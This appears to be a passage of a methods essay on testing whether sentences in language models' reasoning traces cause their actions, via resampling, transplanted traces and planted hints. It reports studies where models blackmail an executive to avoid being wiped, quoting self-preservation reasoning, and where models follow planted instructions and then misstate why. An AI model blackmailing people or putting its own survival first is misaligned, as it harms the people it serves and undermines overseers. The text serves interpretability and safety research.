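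A feature can also appear after the model has, in effect, chosen. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers interrupted gpt-oss-20b at up to 80 points in each trace as it moved around a grid, and forced it to pick a move at once. The move it picked typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. The trace also stated the chosen move in words in 753 decisions, and in 99.87% of these the model's pick had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. A remark in the second half of such a trace could match the action closely without influencing it. Earlier reasoning may still have influenced the choice, since the average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter.

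### The same 74% and 26% on one prompt

Suppose one prompt has 200 rollouts. Half of the traces lean towards refusal from an early sentence on, and 90% of these end in refusal, compared with 10% of the others. Mentions of harm appear in 80% of the traces that lean towards refusal and in 20% of the rest, but they have no effect on the action.

| Start of the trace | Refusals among traces that mention harm | Refusals among traces that don't |
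|---|---|---|
| Leans towards refusal | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Doesn't lean towards refusal | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All 200 rollouts | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The counts are the same as in Set 1 of the earlier invented data, but with two kinds of opening instead of two prompts. In Set 1, prompt fixed effects reduced the 48-point gap to zero. Here the fixed effects don't change the gap because there is only one prompt.

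A researcher who could recognise the early lean could compare traces within each row of the table. But the lean may not show in any wording a coder would notice, and there may be many kinds of lean at different points in the trace.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes a probable real case. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer traces were less accurate (correlation −0.252), which Wang and Reid attribute to the model writing more on attempts that are harder and more prone to error. To check, they sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired traces that followed the same plan, where one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. In these pairs, the association fell to about zero. For 13 independently trained reasoning models taken together, the longer traces were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a set of mathematics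 problems (95% interval −1.0 to 0.0).

A model settles on a plan early, and the plan can affect both how much it writes and whether it answers correctly. Some of the −0.252 may instead come from differences between questions, which the pairing also removes. Still, the result offers another explanation for the finding in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* that, among traces for the same question, shorter ones are more often correct.

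### Resampling from a fixed prefix

The remedy is to hold the early text fixed as well as the prompt. A prefix is the part of a trace written before a given sentence. The researcher picks a prefix h, has the model continue from it many times, and sorts the continuations by whether the next sentence has the feature:

effect at h = P(refusal | h, next sentence has the feature) − P(refusal | h, next sentence lacks it)

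Comparing continuations of the same prefix approximates a randomised experiment. Fixing the prompt and the prefix also fixes the model's probabilities for the next sentence, and the sampler's random numbers determine which sentence the model writes. Those numbers are independent of the ones that determine the rest of the trace. Any early lean is already in the prefix, so it is the same in both groups. In the invented example, continuations of a prefix that leans towards refusal would end in refusal 90% of the time with or without a mention of harm, so the estimated effect of the mention would correctly be zero.

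The comparison needs a lot of samples. If a researcher draws 100 continuations from one prefix, half of them refuse, and half have the feature in the next sentence, the standard error of the gap in refusal rates is 10 percentage points. If only five have the feature, it is 23 points. One solution is to sample from many prefixes and give each its own baseline, as prompt fixed effects do for prompts. A prefix adds nothing to the estimate if the next sentence always has the feature or never does.

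The effect of a sentence can also depend on where it appears in the reasoning. A mention of harm may matter in the third sentence, while the action is still unsettled, and make no difference in the fiftieth. An average over prefixes therefore depends on which prefixes the researcher chose.

### Ideas that come back

A model that doesn't mention harm at one point may mention it two sentences later. The group meant to lack the feature then contains many traces that have it, which shrinks the measured effect.

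Suppose that a mention of harm anywhere in the trace raises the chance of refusal from 10% to 60%. Suppose also that 66% of the continuations that start without the mention bring it up later. Zhuang and Aranguri found this rate for remarks about testing when they restarted traces just before those remarks. The continuations that start without the mention would then end in refusal 43% of the time (0.66 × 60% + 0.34 × 10%), so the measured gap would be 17 percentage points, although the mention raises the chance of refusal by 50.

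Discarding the continuations in which the idea returns would partly undo the randomisation, because only the next sentence was sampled at random, not which continuations stay free of the idea. A continuation that moves quickly towards complying is less likely to mention harm again. The remaining continuations would therefore comply more often for reasons unrelated to the original mention of harm, making the effect of that mention look larger than it is.

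### A sentence does more than its code records

Coders might label the sentence "This would mislead the investors, so I won't send it" as a mention of harm, but it also announces the decision. If refusals are more common after sentences like this, that may be because the sentences announce the decision.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how strongly an answer stated in the reasoning can affect a model's final answer. Researchers gave a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B-Instruct, 150 commonsense questions, each with a written chain of reasoning whose final step stated the answer. Accuracy was 82%. It fell to 29% when they corrupted the final step, but was 83% when they instead corrupted the step before it, which contained supporting reasoning. The model apparently took its answer from the final step and made little use of the reasoning that supported it.

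The researcher can reduce this problem by giving sentences that state a decision their own code in the codebook and by splitting long sentences into clauses. Even so, two sentences that both mention harm may differ in tone, detail or certainty, and resampling measures the average effect of the sentences that share a code.

### Sentences in a blackmail scenario

In October 2025, Macar and colleagues used resampling to test whether the reasons models give for blackmail affect what they do. They used a variant of the scenario in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 would blackmail an executive over an affair. In their variant, the firm plans to wipe the model, and the model reads its email seven minutes before then.

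They used four open reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek R1. From each, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. For every sentence in these traces, they sampled 100 rollouts at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. A model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They also labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, forming a plan or expressing self-preservation.

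Their basic measure, importance, compares two distributions of outcomes. Q(a) is the share of rollouts with outcome a when the sentence stays in place. P(a) is the share when the model resamples from just before the sentence and writes something with a different meaning instead. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

importance = Σₐ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

This measure is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. To decide whether a new sentence had a different meaning, the researchers used a language model to convert both sentences into vectors and measured how similar the vectors were. They counted the meaning as different if the similarity was below the median.

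By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. Macar and colleagues suspected that ideas were returning later in the trace, so they also measured resilience, which is how many times they had to intervene to get rid of an idea:

1. Resample the trace from the target sentence.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, resample again from that sentence and add one to the score.
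4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models. They disappeared after about one to four rounds.

The researchers then recalculated importance using only rollouts in which the idea never came back, a measure they called importance++. For self-preservation sentences, it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, each occurring about half the time, a divergence of that size would mean a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, had higher values. Macar and colleagues conclude that the models' talk of survival does more to justify blackmail after the fact than to cause it.

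Using only rollouts in which the idea does not reappear introduces the selection problem described above. This probably doesn't explain the low values for self-preservation. Survival is less likely to come up in a rollout that drops the blackmail plan, so the selection would tend to exaggerate the effect of self-preservation sentences. The higher values for plans are more open to doubt, because a rollout that never returns to a blackmail plan is by definition unlikely to end in blackmail.

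The low values may only mean that the models were already committed to blackmail by the time they mentioned survival, in which case few sentences at that stage would have made a difference. Sampling noise alone would produce a divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 rollouts with two common outcomes. Values of 0.001 to 0.003 therefore suggest that nearly all rollouts from these points ended the same way, unless the researchers pooled many sentences before calculating the divergence.

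A separate test avoids some of these problems. The researchers added sentences about self-preservation at various points in the traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed, whether they supplied the sentences themselves or got them by resampling the model.

Self-preservation may still play a part in the decision. Every rollout includes the emails announcing the wipe and an instruction for the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing a sentence from the trace therefore leaves most of the pressure in place. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and don't treat it as definitive, since they observed only the models' text, not their internal workings.

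### Sentences the model could have written itself

Many earlier experiments on reasoning traces used sentences that researchers wrote by hand. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences the model generated itself when resampled. They wanted sentences that might deter blackmail by raising doubts, ethical concerns, possible consequences or alternatives, or by suggesting a pause. They wrote some insertions by hand and took others from other models' traces or from the same model's other traces. For the resampled sentences, they had the model generate candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

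Most of the inserted sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar in a whistleblowing scenario and when the researchers chose the insertion points at random.

They also looked at the text just before and after each sentence. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence and carried on.

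| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: changed plan | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: changed plan | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
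| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored inserted sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. In one trace, for example, the researchers inserted "But I'm not sure" after a sentence about a passcode, and the model went on to say that the user wanted it to process emails. But the share of changed plans differed by only 3 to 5 points, so most of the difference in blackmail rates must have arisen later in the trace.

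The advantage of natural sentences does not hold on mathematics problems, where models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. This may be because a correction to a calculation can make sense wherever it appears, unlike a doubt about a plan, which has to fit that plan.

Part of the advantage may also come from content. A sentence that the model writes for a particular point can refer to what it was just considering, whereas "I'm not sure" could refer to anything. The two kinds of sentence share a code but differ in content as well as in how likely the model was to write them.

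### A before-and-after measure for hiring decisions

Sampling 100 rollouts for every sentence is expensive. In their study of Qwen3-8B's interview decisions, Macar and colleagues tried a cheaper design that spreads the sampling over many traces. The job was a mid-level IT role. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters with similar meanings and calculated an effect for each cluster C:

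Effect(C) = average over sentences i in C of [p(yes | trace up to and including i) − p(yes | trace before i)]

A single resample gives little information about one sentence, but the average over a large cluster can be fairly precise. Comparing the probability of a yes just before and just after the sentence also removes any existing tilt toward yes or no in the earlier text, because both probabilities include it.

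The formula compares a sentence with whatever the model would typically write at that point, which includes the same kind of sentence. Let q be the share of continuations in which the model writes it. The chance of a yes beforehand is then q × p(with) + (1 − q) × p(without), and so

after − before = (1 − q) × [p(with) − p(without)]

If the model writes the sentence 98% of the time, a difference of 50 points between having it and not having it appears as a change of only one point under resampling. This is one reason a near-perfect predictor can have almost no measured effect. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, yet the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already determined it. Editing the sentence to read "yes" might well change the decision, as in the experiment with corrupted final steps. Resampling measures how much the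 model's own variation at that point changes the decision, which can be far less than an edit could change it.

The sentence with the most consistent effect was a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate. It raised the chance of a yes on all eight résumés, by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points. Noting that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points on one résumé. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points on another, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about one point on four. If this difference is real, a reader who guessed the effects from the wording would have missed it.

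Effects of one or two points are hard to trust. "Okay, let's see" raised the chance of a yes by 2.0 points on one résumé and lowered it by 1.6 and 1.2 points on two others, though there is no obvious reason for this filler to matter.

The résumés differed only in the name, which suggested whether the candidate was a man or a woman and Black or white. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for white men tended to raise the chance of an interview, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, the sentences in the traces accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. The regression used the original traces without resampling, so it has the same problem as the invented example. If the name changes an early sentence that affects both the later sentences and the decision, the regression will overestimate the effect of the later sentences.

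### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues resampled the text under a fixed prompt, and also changed the prompt while keeping the text fixed. For the second experiment, they gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points over 100 samples. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

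They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first sentence of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The hint could then influence the answer only through the text it had helped to produce.

The share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the supplied text grew longer, and in most traces no single sentence was responsible for the rise. With a hint in the prompt, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it may have been less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices about what to recall or check.

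If influences on an action often build up like this, testing one sentence at a time will find a small effect for each, even when the trace as a whole has a large effect. This is another reason to be cautious about the near-zero result for self-preservation.

The gradual rise doesn't show how much of the influence came from the hint. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a trace that reasons towards answer B would probably push continuations towards B with or without a hint. Repeating the procedure with traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would help to separate the hint's influence from that of the reasoning itself.

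### Setting the trace against the prompt

Other experiments give a model a trace that points to one action and a prompt that points to another. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) paired the prompt from one grid decision with the start of a trace from a different decision that had ended in a different move. The paper used 396 such pairs, with the traces cut at about 10%, 50% and 90% of their length, and forced gpt-oss-20b to choose immediately.

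Across the three cuts, the model gave the trace's move an average probability between 0.598 and 0.673, and the prompt's own move between 0.129 and 0.165. The researchers also made 396 pairs in which the prompt and the trace agreed. With 90% of the trace supplied, the model's top choice matched the trace in 98.5% of the matching pairs and 68.9% of the mismatched ones. The trace therefore influenced the model's choice more than the prompt did, but the prompt also had an effect.

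The transplanted traces often begin by working out where the walls and the goal are, so a trace from another decision gives the model a false description of the grid as well as different reasoning. The model may have reasoned normally from wrong facts. The result for the shortest cut is also surprisingly strong, since the model assigned an average probability of only 0.35 to a trace's eventual move when given the first tenth of that trace with its original prompt. The selected pairs may have been unusual.

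In a smaller test, the researchers added a sentence to each of 240 prefixes. It told the model to double-check and then named the model's second choice as correct. They analysed the 201 cases in which that move differed from the one the model had eventually made. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the sentence switched its choice every time. At 0.95 or above, it did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so an interruption alone can't explain the result. But the model had to choose straight after the sentence, with no chance to notice the mistake.

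How much a model's actions depend on the prompt rather than the trace can change during training. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on household tasks, science experiments and software tool use, and tested checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of training. They replaced each trace with a random one that supported a different action, then forced the agent to act. Later checkpoints more often chose the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone, especially when the substituted trace was short.

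Liu and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on the prompt. Agents' prompts are long and contain the history of the task, and the models put nearly 80% of their attention on the prompt when producing an action. Reasoning still improved the choice of action, but by about the same amount throughout training. Later checkpoints may instead have been better at detecting that a random trace was unrelated to the task, and so ignored it. Either way, a causal result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

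Their training experiment gives some support to the first reading. When they left the final action out of the training signal for 30% of the examples, agents no longer became more likely to stick to the prompt's action as training went on. If that increase came only from better detection of irrelevant traces, it is not obvious why this change would stop it.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a related swap without deliberate conflict, in which one checkpoint received another's arithmetic reasoning on the same problem. Replacing a complete trace from an earlier checkpoint with one from the fully trained model raised accuracy by 7 percentage points when the earlier checkpoint answered, and by 4 points when the fully trained model did. The researchers conclude that the reasoning has a clear causal effect on the output. However,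 the complete traces stopped just before the final answer, so the model may only have had to copy a result already worked out in the trace.

### Hints planted in the reasoning

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, published in March 2026, reports a test with an even more direct intervention. The researchers asked DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B for lists with a predictable member, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the answers to that request. The researchers then started the model's trace with a sentence telling it to leave out the expected item. One version gave a mild reason, such as that political propaganda had exploited Einstein's name. An extreme version expressed hatred of humans.

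The table shows how often the expected item still appeared, averaged over 50 questions.

| Model | No hint | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The question was the same in every condition and the researchers decided which traces received a hint, so the hints clearly caused the omissions. It is less clear which part of the hint caused them, because every hint contained an instruction to avoid the item and none gave a reason alone. For the two Qwen models, hints with a sensible reason and hints with an absurd one worked about equally well, which suggests that the instruction mattered most.

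The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. After an extreme hint, the models acknowledged the planted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, depending on the model, so asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for an experiment.

A similar problem affects *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of a model that chooses where to move from what it sees. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning trace with a fixed one and left the images, the instructions and the model unchanged. They argue that any change in the decision must come from the content of the trace. That follows, because the fixed trace doesn't depend on the scene. But one of the fixed traces ends with the words "Navigation decision: turn right", so a changed decision could show only that the model carries out a decision already written in the trace.

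### Whether supplied text is a fair test

Supplied text may be unlike anything the model would have written at that point, and the model may respond to the strangeness as well as the meaning. Wang and Reid checked 335 longer rewrites of reasoning traces against what the target model would have produced. Every one failed at its first token, even when the target model itself had written the rewrite under a different instruction.

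Models also process their own text differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. Entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued other text. When five models answered the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own responses. This difference was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A trace from another model can therefore make a large model's continuations more varied, regardless of the trace's content.

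Some models can report that someone has tampered with their text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models for simple preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster video games, and inserted reasoning that favoured the option the model normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 caught about 35% of the insertions and never flagged genuine text, which gives a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases.

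A model could return to its usual preference without noticing anything odd, because the question itself makes that preference likely, even after natural text. Across models and insertion methods, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between detecting an insertion and resisting it. They couldn't edit Claude's real trace, so they inserted its reasoning into its visible response, which may have made the tampering easier to spot.

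The objection that supplied text is strange is strongest when the text has little effect. The model may have ignored the handwritten doubts about blackmail because they didn't fit, so the weak response doesn't show that doubts are unimportant. When supplied text has a large effect, as with the planted hints, its strangeness is a less likely explanation. A crude sentence about hating humans is very unnatural in a reasoning trace, yet the Qwen models followed it more than 90% of the time.

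In the studies with large effects, the supplied text usually names the action, whether that is a move on the grid, an item to avoid or the answer to a question. The handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario only raised a consideration, and they had little effect. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the difference in effect. But mentions of harm also raise a consideration without naming an action, so the finding that models follow a planted instruction is weak evidence about whether noticing a harm leads them to refuse.

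Resampling is better suited to that question, but only if continuations from the same prefix sometimes mention the harm and sometimes don't. If GPT-5.5 almost never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud, 100 continuations might contain one example or none. A researcher would then have to insert the sentence, which would show how the model responds when someone else points out the harm.
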